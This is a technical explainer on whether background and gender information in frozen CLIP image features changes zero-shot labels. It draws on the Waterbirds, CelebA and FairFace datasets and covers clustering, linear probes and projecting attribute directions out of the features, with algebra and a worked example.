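# Backgrounds and demographic attributes in frozen CLIP features: does projecting them out change zero-shot predictions?

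## What are frozen CLIP features, and how do they label an image?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI published in 2021. One turns images into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and the other does the same for text. After training, a photo's vector is more similar to the vector of a caption that fits it than to the vector of one that doesn't. CLIP can therefore classify photos with no further training. The user writes one phrase per class, and each photo gets the class whose phrase has the most similar vector. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos note in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) that image search, content moderation and recommendation systems run on such vectors.

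*Frozen features* are the vectors that a trained encoder (either of CLIP's two networks) outputs when its weights are kept fixed. Besides the class, the vector of a bird photo can reflect whether the background is sea or forest, and the vector of a portrait can reflect whether the face looks male or female. Photos may then cluster by background or by gender. Such clusters show that a property is *encoded* in the features, meaning it can be recovered from them, but not that it is *used*, meaning the prediction depends on it. A more direct test of use removes the property's direction from the vectors and checks whether the predicted labels change.

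### Two encoders and one vector space

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet using 500,000 search queries. They tried two designs for the image encoder: the ResNet, which is a convolutional network, and the Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. In a name such as ViT-L/14, L means the model is large and 14 is the width of each patch in pixels. The text encoder is also a transformer. A linear map after each encoder gives the image and text vectors the same number of dimensions, and the model then divides each vector by its length.

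Every vector now has length 1, so the vectors differ only in direction. The similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. For unit vectors, this equals the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

CLIP trains on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. For each batch, the program computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text, about a billion numbers, of which only 32,768 belong to true pairs. For each image, a softmax (a function that turns a list of scores into probabilities) runs over the similarities with all the texts, and the loss penalises a low probability for the true text. The program then does the same for each text over all the images, and averages the two losses. A learned scale factor, which Radford and colleagues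 capped at 100, multiplies the similarities before the softmax.

This loss does not separate the thing a caption names from its surroundings. If open sea in a picture makes a caption about gulls more probable, then encoding the sea lowers the loss, even though the caption is about the bird. Sarridis and colleagues describe such co-occurrences as shortcuts that the training objective exploits. Backgrounds therefore probably leave some trace in the vectors. Whether that trace affects the label depends on the classifier.

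### A linear classifier made of text

A *zero-shot classifier* uses the text vectors of prompts as its weights, with no training on the task. The usual prompt puts the class name in a short template, "a photo of a [class name]", because single words are rare among the texts that CLIP trained on. The template alone raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. Averaging the text vectors of 80 templates added another 3.5 points. With both methods, Radford and colleagues' best model labelled 76.2% of ImageNet correctly without using any of the benchmark's 1.28 million training images.

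Take two classes, and write x for the unit-length vector of an image, t₁ for the text vector of "a photo of a waterbird" and t₀ for that of "a photo of a landbird". The image's score for each class is a cosine similarity, t₁·x or t₀·x. The *margin* is the first score minus the second:

m(x) = t₁·x − t₀·x = (t₁ − t₀)·x = w·x, where w = t₁ − t₀.

The label is "waterbird" if m(x) is positive and "landbird" if it is negative. The softmax turns this margin into a probability of "waterbird", 1/(1 + e^(−s·m(x))), where s is the learned scale factor. Because s is positive, it never changes the label, but a large s can turn a small margin into a high probability. For example, if the two cosines are 0.27 and 0.25, the margin is only 0.02, but with s at 100 the probability of "waterbird" is about 0.88.

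Radford and colleagues describe the final layer of CLIP's zero-shot classifier as a logistic regression with unit-length inputs, unit-length weights and no bias term. The text encoder generates the weights. In *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023) write these weights as a matrix in which each row is the vector of one class prompt. With two classes, the predicted label depends only on the difference between the two rows, w, so anything the two text vectors have in common cancels out.

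So the image vector x affects the label only through its dot product with w, even though x has hundreds of entries. Two images with the same w·x get the same label, however much they differ otherwise. A background could be easy to detect from the vectors and still have no effect on the label, provided that changing it moves x only at right angles to w.

A trained classifier has a bias term that shifts the cut-off between classes to suit the data. Without one, the cut-off here is always zero. If all the photos in a collection lean slightly towards "landbird", perhaps because of their photographic style, the classifier will label too many of them as landbirds on every background. Low accuracy on waterbirds can therefore come from this general offset, even if the background has no effect.

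Changing the wording of the prompts also changes w. For hair colour, *SegDebias* (Wu and Cai, 2025) contrasts "A photo of a celebrity with blond hair" with "A photo of a celebrity with dark hair". Sarridis and colleagues use a set of descriptions for each class, including "platinum blonde" for one and "grey", "auburn" and "bald" for the other. These are different classifiers on the same frozen features, and one could depend on gender more than the other.

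The standard prompts for birds use the labels "waterbird" and "landbird", which contain the words "water" and "land". "Waterbird" plausibly pulls w towards pictures of water, in which case some of the dependence on background would come from the label's name. Sarridis and colleagues worried about a similar problem in UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures of city and country cars on city and country backgrounds. They wrote prompts with car types such as "sedan" and "pickup" so that the words "urban" and "country" would not bring the background into the text.

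### Waterbirds and its four groups

A *spurious attribute* is a property that is correlated with the label in some data but does not define it. The background of a bird photo is a common example, because gulls are often near water but a gull in a forest is still a gull. The *core feature* is the part of the vector that encodes what does define the label, here the bird itself. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) uses simulated data in which the two are separate, with 100 coordinates for each. A CLIP vector is not divided this way, so someone has to find the part that encodes the background, and that part may also encode some of the bird.

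Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) to study classifiers that rely on backgrounds. They used bird photographs from CUB, a dataset that includes each bird's species and a pixel-level outline. They labeled seabirds (such as gulls, puffins and pelicans) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of scenery photographs. The scenes showed either water (oceans or natural lakes) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forests).

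Pasting let them choose the background for each bird. In the training split, they put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the validation and test splits, they put half of each class on each background.

A *group* is the set of all images that share one label and one attribute value, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. In the *aligned* groups the attribute agrees with the label, and in the *conflicting* groups it contradicts it. Sagawa and colleagues give the size of the training split, 4,795 images, and of its smallest group, 56 waterbirds on land. *ExMap* (2024), a later paper on group robustness, lists the remaining counts:

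| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| **Landbird** | aligned: 3,498 training, 2,255 test | conflicting: 184 training, 2,255 test |
| **Waterbird** | conflicting: 56 training, 642 test | aligned: 1,057 training, 642 test |

In the training split, 98% of the birds on land backgrounds are landbirds, so a land background nearly determines the class. In the test split, 22% of the birds on each background are waterbirds, so the background doesn't help predict the class. The test classes are still unequal in size, with 4,510 landbirds and 1,284 waterbirds.

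The usual metric is *worst-group accuracy*, the share of correct labels in the group where that share is lowest. The *gap* is the average accuracy minus the worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues showed that average accuracy can be high even when worst-group accuracy is low. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the standard way and got 97.3% on average but 60.0% in the worst group, a gap of 37.3 points.

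Average accuracy can be calculated in two ways. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the *training* split, while a simple average counts every test image equally. A classifier that uses only the background and ignores the bird gets both aligned groups right and both conflicting groups wrong. Its average accuracy is 95% with the training weights and 50% with the simple average, and its worst-group accuracy is zero either way. Averages and gaps from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same weights.

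Zero-shot CLIP never trains on the skewed split, so the 95% association there cannot explain any tie between its labels and the backgrounds. Any such tie has to come from the web data or the prompts. Yeo, Mao and colleagues report in *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) that zero-shot CLIP still does worse on the conflicting groups, and they chose Waterbirds because this disparity appears without any tuning. The training split matters again when a researcher uses it to locate the background in the vectors. Bird and background nearly coincide in that split, so a direction that separates the backgrounds will tend to separate the birds too.

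The size of the disparity varies widely between CLIP models, so a result about one is weak evidence about another. Sarridis and colleagues ran 194 public CLIP-type models on UrbanCars. Three of them were within two points of each other on ImageNet, but their worst-group accuracies ranged from 31.2% to 86.4%.

### Faces: hair colour in CelebA, and FairFace

The second standard test uses CelebA, a set of over 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. Later studies credit the dataset to Liu, Luo and colleagues and their *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014). Sagawa and colleagues used blond hair as the label and male as the spurious attribute. The two classes are usually called "blond" and "dark", but "dark" includes everyone who isn't blond, such as people who are bald or have red or grey hair. A prompt about dark hair describes some of these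 people badly, which can cause mistakes that have nothing to do with gender.

These are existing photographs, so nobody could rearrange them as Sagawa and colleagues rearranged the birds, and the association runs through every split. *ExMap* lists 71,629 dark-haired women, 66,874 dark-haired men, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men in the training split. Women make up 94% of the blond group, while the dark-haired group is split almost evenly, so the words "aligned" and "conflicting" fit less neatly here. Blond men plainly conflict with the association, but dark-haired women, the largest group, conflict with it only in that dark hair is somewhat less common among women than among men.

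CelebA's test split has 19,962 faces, of which 180 are blond men, typically the group with the lowest accuracy. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA is therefore often measured on only those 180 photographs. If the true accuracy were 75%, the standard error from sampling would be about three points, so a difference of two or three points between separate samples of that size could easily be due to chance. Comparing two classifiers on the same photographs is less noisy, since the hard cases are hard for both. The smallest test group in Waterbirds has 642 images, so its sampling error is smaller.

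FairFace is used for questions about race and age as well as gender. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) collected its 108,501 face images, mostly from a public set of Flickr photographs. Existing collections contained mostly white faces, and they aimed for a balance between seven race groups (White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino). The labels include two genders and nine age bands, from 0–2 to 70 and over (*Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition*, 2024).

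Kärkkäinen and Joo had three crowd workers judge each face and kept a label if at least two agreed. If all three differed, they asked three more, and discarded the image if those disagreed as well. They then trained a model on the labels and rechecked by hand every image where the model's prediction differed from the label. The labels therefore record how people look to strangers, which may differ from how they identify themselves. This limitation is tolerable for work on CLIP because the image encoder also receives only a person's appearance.

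FairFace labels faces with demographic attributes but defines no classification task, so it has no target label like "waterbird" or "blond hair" for gender to interfere with. It also has no worst-group accuracy unless a researcher adds a task. Researchers can instead rank the faces by their similarity to a text query and count how many from each group appear at the top. This uses the same frozen features and dot product as before, but the result is the make-up of a ranked list, where a face can move up or down without any label changing.

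## What do clusters and probes show about backgrounds and demographic attributes?

Clustering sorts image vectors into groups by similarity, without using labels. If the groups match a background or a gender, the features encode that property. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on frozen features to predict a property the researcher has chosen in advance, so it tests for encoding more directly. Neither method uses the prompts, so neither can show whether a zero-shot label depends on the property.

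### How clustering works

The most common algorithm, k-means, starts with k points called centres, where k is the chosen number of clusters. It assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. For two unit-length vectors x and y, the squared distance is 2 − 2x·y, so vectors with a high cosine similarity are close together.

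K-means reduces the squared distances between image vectors and the means of their clusters. The total squared distance of the vectors from their overall mean is fixed, so reducing the part within clusters increases the part between them. K-means therefore tends to divide images along the directions in which their vectors vary most.

Agglomerative clustering starts with each image in its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups, while affinity propagation picks some images as representatives and doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (Lowe, Haurum and colleagues, 2024) compared several algorithms on 26 datasets, using ImageNet-trained encoders rather than CLIP. Agglomerative clustering did slightly better than the rest when given the true number of groups, but the differences between encoders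 and datasets looked similar across algorithms.

They scored the clusters by *adjusted mutual information* (AMI), which measures agreement with known labels and corrects for chance. In its common form,

AMI = (I − E[I]) / (½(H(C) + H(A)) − E[I]).

H(C) and H(A) are the entropies (amounts of uncertainty) of the cluster and the attribute. I is the mutual information between cluster and attribute, which measures how much knowing an image's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its attribute. E[I] is the average value of I over random shuffles of the labels. AMI is 1 when clusters and labels match exactly and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

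*Purity*, a simpler score, is the share of images that have the most common attribute value in their own cluster. It rises as clusters get smaller, and reaches 100% when every image has a cluster to itself. AMI falls when an attribute value is spread over many clusters. With two genders and 1,000 equally large clusters, each containing only men or only women, purity would be 100% but AMI only about 0.18.

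### Clusters of birds and faces

In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) ran affinity propagation on CLIP vectors from Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs with settings such as beds and benches. They clustered each class separately, so no cluster mixes landbirds with waterbirds. The last column below, calculated from their group counts, gives the baseline, which is the purity of a single cluster per class.

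| Dataset | Images | Clusters | Purity by background or gender | Purity with one cluster per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds** | 5,994 | 180 | 93.7% | 86.0% |
| **CelebA** | 182,637 | 1,089 | 98.2% | 58.0% |
| **MetaShift** | 1,105 | 113 | 72.5% | 63.2% |

The Waterbirds score is high partly because most images in each class share a background. Clustering cuts the share of images that don't match their cluster's majority background from 14.0% to 6.3%. For gender in CelebA, that share falls from 42.0% to 1.8%, which is much stronger evidence that the features encode the attribute. Some of that drop may come from grouping photographs by person, because CelebA's test split has about 20 photographs of each celebrity, and these nearly always share a gender label.

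The birds themselves also affect the clusters, and a single cluster can reflect body shape, pose and scenery at once. In *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026), clusters of CLIP vectors matched bird species with an AMI of about 0.70, compared with 0.96 for DINOv3, an encoder trained on images without captions. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) describes subgroups that a different method found among the waterbirds. One subgroup contains grebes, auklets and other birds with compact, rounded bodies, often in front of bamboo. Another contains standing gulls on a wide range of backgrounds.

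*Who's in and who's out?* (2024) plots CLIP vectors for photographs of 597 people in the Chicago Face Database, who reported their own gender and race. The vectors cluster visibly by both, although people of the same gender and race fall into several clusters. The evidence is a plot, with no score to measure the clustering.

The number of clusters affects which attributes appear. *Feature Representation in Deep Metric Embeddings* (2021) applied k-means to vectors from a face-recognition network, with k set to two, four and eight. Skin tone was the most prominent attribute, followed by gender and then age. *FairCal* (2021) divided features from FaceNet, another face-recognition network, into 100 clusters and found groups as specific as Indian men with moustaches. So an attribute that is missing from a two-way split may still be in the features.

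The clusters also depend on the method and the vectors it uses. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) clusters Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of features occur together and mostly capture texture. Clustering these led to more robust classifiers than clustering the other features it compared, though some land backgrounds were still grouped with the water ones. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) had less success with SpRAy, a method that clusters estimates of how much each part of an image or network contributed to an output. On CelebA, SpRAy often grouped faces by background colour instead of gender, and automatic algorithms, including k-means, almost never produced usable group labels from its output. SpRAy starts from different vectors than Luo and colleagues used, so this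 doesn't contradict the purity they found.

### Probes for 29 facial attributes

Dai and Joshi (2024), in *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, trained a separate linear probe for each of 29 CelebA attributes on features from CLIP's frozen ViT-L/14 encoder. They chose attributes that are unevenly distributed between men and women, from subtle ones such as narrow eyes to obvious ones such as hats.

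If most people with an attribute are women, an ordinary probe for that attribute could score well by detecting gender. To remove this advantage, Dai and Joshi weighted each training image by the size of the training set divided by the size of the image's group. On Waterbirds, for example, this gives each waterbird on land a weight of 4,795/56, or about 86, and each landbird on land a weight of about 1.4. All four groups then have the same total weight, so the spurious attribute alone no longer helps to predict the label.

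More than 25 of the 29 probes passed 75% accuracy in their worst group, and the best five passed 95%. Random guessing gives 50%, so 75% is modest, but it shows that these attributes are linearly readable among both men and women. If zero-shot CLIP does badly on one of these attributes for men, missing information is an unlikely cause, and the weights that the prompts supply are a more likely one.

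Dai and Joshi fitted their probes to thousands of labelled faces, using gender labels for the balancing. The zero-shot weights w come from the text encoder and may depend on gender much more or much less than the probes do, so the probes can't show how those weights behave.

### Why clusters do not determine the label

Clusters and probes are evidence that the features encode an attribute. The model uses that attribute in a prediction if changing only the part of the vector that carries it would change the prediction. A little algebra shows why an attribute can be encoded without being used.

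Take the images of one class, say waterbirds, and let d be the mean vector of those on water minus the mean vector of those on land. If a share p of the images has a water background, the difference between backgrounds contributes

p(1 − p)|d|²

to the variance of the vectors. The larger this is compared with other sources of variance, the more likely k-means is to split the images by background. The average margin on water differs from the average margin on land by

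w·d = |w| |d| cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and d. This angle has no effect on the clusters, but it can decide whether the background matters to the margin at all. Even then, a shift in the margin changes a label only if it carries some images across zero.

An attribute can therefore appear in clusters or not, and affect zero-shot predictions or not, in any combination. The background in Waterbirds does both. It appears in Luo and colleagues' clusters, and when Dai and Joshi erased the backgrounds from the photographs, the zero-shot accuracy of three CLIP models rose for landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, and fell for waterbirds on water, where the background had been helping.

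Gender in CelebA can dominate the clusters and still have almost no effect on a probe's predictions. Nearly every cluster in Luo and colleagues' analysis consists overwhelmingly of one gender. Yet Dai and Joshi's five best probes mislabel fewer than 5% of the faces in every group, so gender can determine only a few of their predictions. This can happen when the vectors of men and women differ mainly in directions perpendicular to a probe's weights.

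A network can also use an attribute that forms no visible cluster. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses an experiment from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), in which a small network learned two yes-or-no tasks. One depended on a simple linear feature of the input and the other on a highly nonlinear one. The network did both tasks perfectly on new data, and the last step for each was a linear classifier applied to the same layer. But the linear feature explained over 50% of that layer's variance and the nonlinear one only about 5%. A plot of the directions with the most variance showed clear clusters for the linear feature and no visible trace of the nonlinear one.

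The same could happen in CLIP, where margins are often small. If w has length 0.5, a background that moves a vector by 0.04 along w changes the margin by 0.02, enough to cancel a margin of that size. The squared length of this shift is 0.0016. If two typical photos have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the squared distance between them is 0.4. The shift is less than half a percent of that, so k-means would almost certainly miss it.

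Rare groups are also hard to see because they contribute less variance. Men make up 5.7% of the blond people in CelebA's training split, so p(1 − p) is about 0.054, compared with 0.25 for an even split. For the same d, gender contributes about a fifth as much variance. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) found that k-means and similar algorithms often missed small clusters even when these were well separated. The small groups were often the ones the classifier did worst on.

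If the task is to tell dogs from cats, dog breed is probably an example of the remaining combination, neither clustered nor used. *Image Clustering with External Guidance* (2023) reports that k-means on CLIP features mixed the breeds together, with an adjusted Rand index (another chance-corrected measure of agreement) of only 23.4%. A classifier that compares "a photo of a dog" with "a photo of a cat" needs little information about breed. If the prompts named breeds, the same faint differences would decide the label.

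The amount of background information in an encoder's features is a poor guide to how much the background affects its output. Lowe and colleagues clustered ImageNet pictures with the object covered up, so that only the background could make the clusters match the object's class. A supervised ResNet-50 scored an AMI of 26%, and VICReg, a ResNet-50 trained without labels, scored 19%. They then pasted objects onto backgrounds from either the same class or a random one. Random backgrounds lowered the supervised encoder's score by 11 points and VICReg's by 18. VICReg's features held less information about the class in the background, yet a misleading background disturbed its clusters more. Lowe and colleagues suggest that supervised encoders are better at prioritizing the object. The test measures effects on clusters, not on labels.

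Clusters are a better guide to which features a classifier uses when the classifier is a trained probe. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the penalty that training usually places on large weights. If the data's standard deviation is ten times smaller along one direction than along another, a probe needs a weight ten times larger on that direction to get the same spread of margins. The penalty on the squared weight is then 100 times larger. Trained probes therefore rely more on high-variance directions, which also produce the clusters.

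Rescaling the features to equal variance in every direction removed this preference and raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points for a ResNet-50 trained on the task. The rescaling made no significant difference on a text dataset, and Holstege and colleagues caution that high-variance features are not always the spurious ones. Zero-shot weights are not fitted to the task's images, so there is even less reason to expect them to follow the clusters.

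### Clusters as a source of hypotheses

Clusters can still point to properties that nobody thought to label. Sohoni and colleagues point out that a classifier's output depends only on the features, so it would be equally accurate on two subgroups with the same distribution of features. A large gap in accuracy therefore means that the subgroups are at least partly separable, and the larger the gap, the more separable they must be. However, two subgroups can be far apart and still have the same accuracy. The separation may also lie mostly along the direction of the classifier's weights, where ordinary clustering could miss it, so their method, GEORGE, can also cluster images by their position along that direction alone.

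GEORGE normally trains a network on the task and clusters its features within each class. On Waterbirds, one cluster captured at least 91% of the waterbirds on land in every trial. These birds made up as little as 19% of that cluster, compared with 5% of the class. Using frozen features from BiT, a large pretrained image model, raised the minimum share of blond men in the best CelebA cluster for them from 14% to 93%, but the share of all blond men that the cluster captured fell from 88% to 68%. On Waterbirds, the BiT features did worse than the task-trained features.

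These clusters also gave a rough indication of poor performance. A standard classifier with 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds scored 76.8% in its worst cluster and 63.3% in its true worst group. On a set of skin-lesion images, a cluster of benign lesions that nobody had labelled as a group appeared in 70% of trials. At least 77% of the lesions in this cluster had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in the other clusters. A separate measurement confirmed that the classifier was worse at telling benign lesions that had needed a biopsy from malignant ones.

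*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) clusters images using CLIP-type vectors, the true labels and the classifier's predictions, so images in a cluster tend to have similar content and similar errors. In 1,235 tests with a known problem group, some built from CelebA, it found the group 36% of the time, which was 12 percentage points better than earlier methods.

*Spelunka* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) starts from the model's output instead of from clusters. It ranks images by their similarity to a text query, captions them automatically, and checks which words are more common among the top results than in the whole collection. For the query "person" on FairFace, the description "Asian man" was 6.9 percentage points more common among one CLIP model's top results. Of 15 such associations across several models, 14 had the same direction in a second set of faces. The method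 also outperformed a clustering baseline adapted from Domino at finding features associated with a query. This approach is closer to how the model is used than a cluster plot is, but a word that is common among the top results may only occur alongside whatever raised their scores.

In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) checked that the patterns in CLIP's vectors were more than noise by comparing the vectors with randomly rotated copies, since random rotation destroys any preferred directions. Vectors of ImageNet photographs had clear structure that the rotated copies lacked, while vectors of white-noise images did not. The researchers then searched the Waterbirds vectors for recurring directions, without using background labels, and identified some that described scenery. To test whether these directions mattered to the label, they removed them and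 measured accuracy again.

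## How does removing a direction change a zero-shot prediction?

Removing a direction sets one component of each image vector to zero and keeps everything else. Because a zero-shot score is a dot product, the size of the change in the margin is exactly the classifier's weight along the direction times the image's component along it. If either is zero, the margin stays the same.

### The change in the margin

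Let v be a vector of length 1 that points along the attribute direction, for example from land backgrounds towards water backgrounds. Researchers estimate v from prompts or from images, and the algebra is the same for both. The component of an image vector x along v is the dot product v·x. Removing it gives

x′ = x − (v·x)v.

The new vector has no component along v, since v·x′ = v·x − (v·x)(v·v) = 0. Its margin is

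m(x′) = w·x′ = w·x − (w·v)(v·x).

Removing v changes the margin by −(w·v)(v·x). The label flips if (w·v)(v·x) has the same sign as the original margin and is larger in absolute value. Suppose w·v is 0.1 and a photo's component along v is 0.15, so its margin falls by 0.015. If the margin was 0.02, it falls to 0.005 and the label is still "waterbird". If it was 0.01, it falls to −0.005 and the label changes to "landbird".

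Clusters and probes give information only about v·x. The other factor, w·v, comes from the class prompts.

For any one pair of prompts, removing a direction usually has little effect on the prediction. Zeng (2026), in *DEFTS*, points out that CLIP's predictions depend only on the part of the image vector that lies in the span of the class text vectors (all their weighted sums). ViT-L/14 vectors have 768 dimensions, and two class prompts span only two of them. Setting an image's components in the other 766 to zero would leave every label unchanged. A random direction lies almost entirely in those 766, so if w has length 0.5, removing one would typically move a margin by less than 0.001.

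When there are more classes, more directions affect the prediction, but some still have very little effect. Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026), in *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, removed the 164 directions, a fifth of the total, along which ViT-L/14's image and text vectors varied least. Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet (the share of photos whose true class is among the five with the highest scores) fell only from 91.2% to 91.1%. Removing 164 directions chosen at random from the same set of axes lowered it to 89.3%.

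To remove several directions at once, Chuang and colleagues put the vectors of attribute prompts into the columns of a matrix A and calculate

P = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying a vector by P removes its entire component in the span of those columns. If v₁, v₂ and so on are unit vectors at right angles to each other that cover the same span, the margin changes by −(w·v₁)(v₁·x) − (w·v₂)(v₂·x) − …. These terms can have opposite signs and partly cancel, so removing more directions doesn't always change the margin more.

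### Projecting images, texts or both

For a single direction, P = I − vvᵀ. This matrix is symmetric, and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. Together, these two properties give

w·(Px) = (Pw)·x = (Pw)·(Px).

Removing the direction from the images, the texts or both therefore gives the same labels. Chuang and colleagues project the text vectors, RoboShot projects the image vectors (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2023, *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*), and *PRISM* (2025) projects both. If all three used the same orthogonal projection and nothing else, they would produce the same labels, so any differences in their results must come from the directions they remove or from additional steps. RoboShot, for example, also strengthens components expected to be helpful.

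The equality holds only for orthogonal projections, where the part removed is at right angles to the part kept. *LEACE* (2023) describes a way to make an attribute unreadable to linear classifiers while changing the vectors as little as possible. Its projection is generally oblique. For one direction, an oblique projection computes a·x for an image x and subtracts that multiple of a different vector, b, so the margin changes by −(w·b)(a·x). Applying the same matrix to the texts would change the margin by −(w·a)(b·x) instead, which could lead to different labels.

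### Rescaling after the projection

Removing v shortens a unit-length image vector x to length √(1 − (v·x)²). Some methods, including RoboShot, then divide the vector by its new length. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) attributes a drop in the cosine similarities of projected CLIP vectors to this step. But rescaling an image's vector cannot change its zero-shot label, because it divides all of that image's class scores by the same positive number. It can change how images rank against each other, since different images lose different amounts of length.

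Rescaling the text vectors to unit length after the projection can change labels. Suppose v is the vector of a prompt about water, and its cosine similarity is 0.70 with the waterbird prompt and 0.66 with the landbird prompt. Projecting out v shortens the two class vectors to lengths of 0.714 and 0.751. A photo that scores 0.145 for "waterbird" and 0.150 for "landbird" with these shortened vectors is labeled "landbird". Dividing each score by the length of its class vector gives 0.203 and 0.200, which changes the label to "waterbird". This flip would happen whatever the photo's original component along v was, so it isn't evidence that the photo's background affected the label.

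In *WRING Out the Bias*, Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026) derive the factor involved, which is the vector's length before the projection divided by its length afterwards. Here the factor is 1.40 for the waterbird prompt and 1.33 for the landbird prompt. They are mainly concerned that it also magnifies a query's associations with other attributes. In an image search with a single query, every image's score is multiplied by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change.

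### Centring

The basic formula subtracts the whole of v·x, including any part that all the images share. Write E[v·x] for the average of v·x over a set of images. The change in the margin then splits into two terms:

−(w·v)(v·x) = −(w·v)E[v·x] − (w·v)(v·x − E[v·x]).

The first term is the same for every image. Since a zero-shot classifier's cut-off is always zero, this constant can flip labels even if v doesn't distinguish between the groups. For example, if v·x is 0.2 for every photo and w·v is 0.1, removal lowers every margin by 0.02, so all photos with margins between 0 and 0.02 switch from "waterbird" to "landbird". A researcher who only counted changed labels could mistake these switches for reliance on the background.

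The constant would be zero if the image vectors were centred on the origin, but they are not. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, studied vectors from CLIP's ViT-B/32 model before normalisation to length 1. The length of the mean vector was 0.94 times the square root of the vectors' total variance for images and 1.03 times for captions, so the mean accounts for about half of the average squared length. Most of this offset lies in a few coordinates, so the size of the constant depends heavily on v.

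The constant is likely to be larger when v comes from a single prompt. If v is the vector of "This is a picture of a forest", then v·x is the cosine similarity between that sentence and a photo, which is usually positive even for photos without trees. RoboShot uses differences between prompts, such as a water prompt minus a land prompt, which cancel much of what the two prompts have in common. Chuang and colleagues' matrix A contains the prompt vectors themselves. Its span includes their sum as well as their differences, so the projection also removes what the prompts have in common.

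*Centred removal* avoids the constant by subtracting only an image's deviation from the average:

x′ = x − (v·x − v·μ)v,

where μ is the mean image vector. The average margin then stays the same. *LEACE* includes this correction, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) uses the same formula on frozen features. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, use a variant. After projecting, they restore a fixed component along the removed directions, which they calculate from the images whose attribute a classifier finds hardest to predict. Projecting only the texts can't centre anything by itself, but adding (w·v)(v·μ) to every margin has the same effect.

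Centring shifts all margins by the same amount, so it doesn't change the difference between two groups' average margins. That difference is therefore a safer measure of the background's effect than a count of changed labels.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models* (Lu, Chai and Wang, 2025) shifts the image vectors instead of projecting them. It moves all images with the same background by the same amount, so the margin changes by one constant for water and another for land. This requires a background label for every image, either supplied or predicted by CLIP. Projection needs no background labels once v is known, but it also removes differences along v between photos with the same background.

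### A worked example with two features

Suppose each photo has only two features. The first is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the second is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. Let w = (0.5, 0.8), so the classifier puts more weight on the background than on the bird. It predicts "waterbird" when the margin is positive. The feature vectors are longer than 1, but scaling them to length 1 wouldn't change any predictions.

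| Group | Features | Original margin | After removing (0, 1) | After removing (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbird on water** | (1, 1) | 1.3 | 0.5 | −0.016 |
| **Waterbird on land** | (1, −1) | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.112 |
| **Landbird on water** | (−1, 1) | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.112 |
| **Landbird on land** | (−1, −1) | −1.3 | −0.5 | 0.016 |

Before the removal, the classifier mislabels both groups whose background conflicts with the bird. The margin for a waterbird on land is −0.3, the sum of 0.5 from the bird and −0.8 from the background. The true background direction is v = (0, 1), with w·v = 0.8 and, for this photo, v·x = −1. Removing it adds 0.8 to the margin, which becomes 0.5, so the label is now correct. For a waterbird on water, the same removal lowers the margin from 1.3 to 0.5, so the label doesn't change, although most of the original margin came from the background.

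In real photos the bird feature varies. If a waterbird on water is small and blurred, its bird feature might be −0.2. Its original margin of 0.7 gives the right label, but removing the background reduces the margin to −0.1, which gives the wrong one. Removal can therefore lower accuracy in the aligned groups while raising it in the conflicting ones, so average accuracy may barely change even though many labels have.

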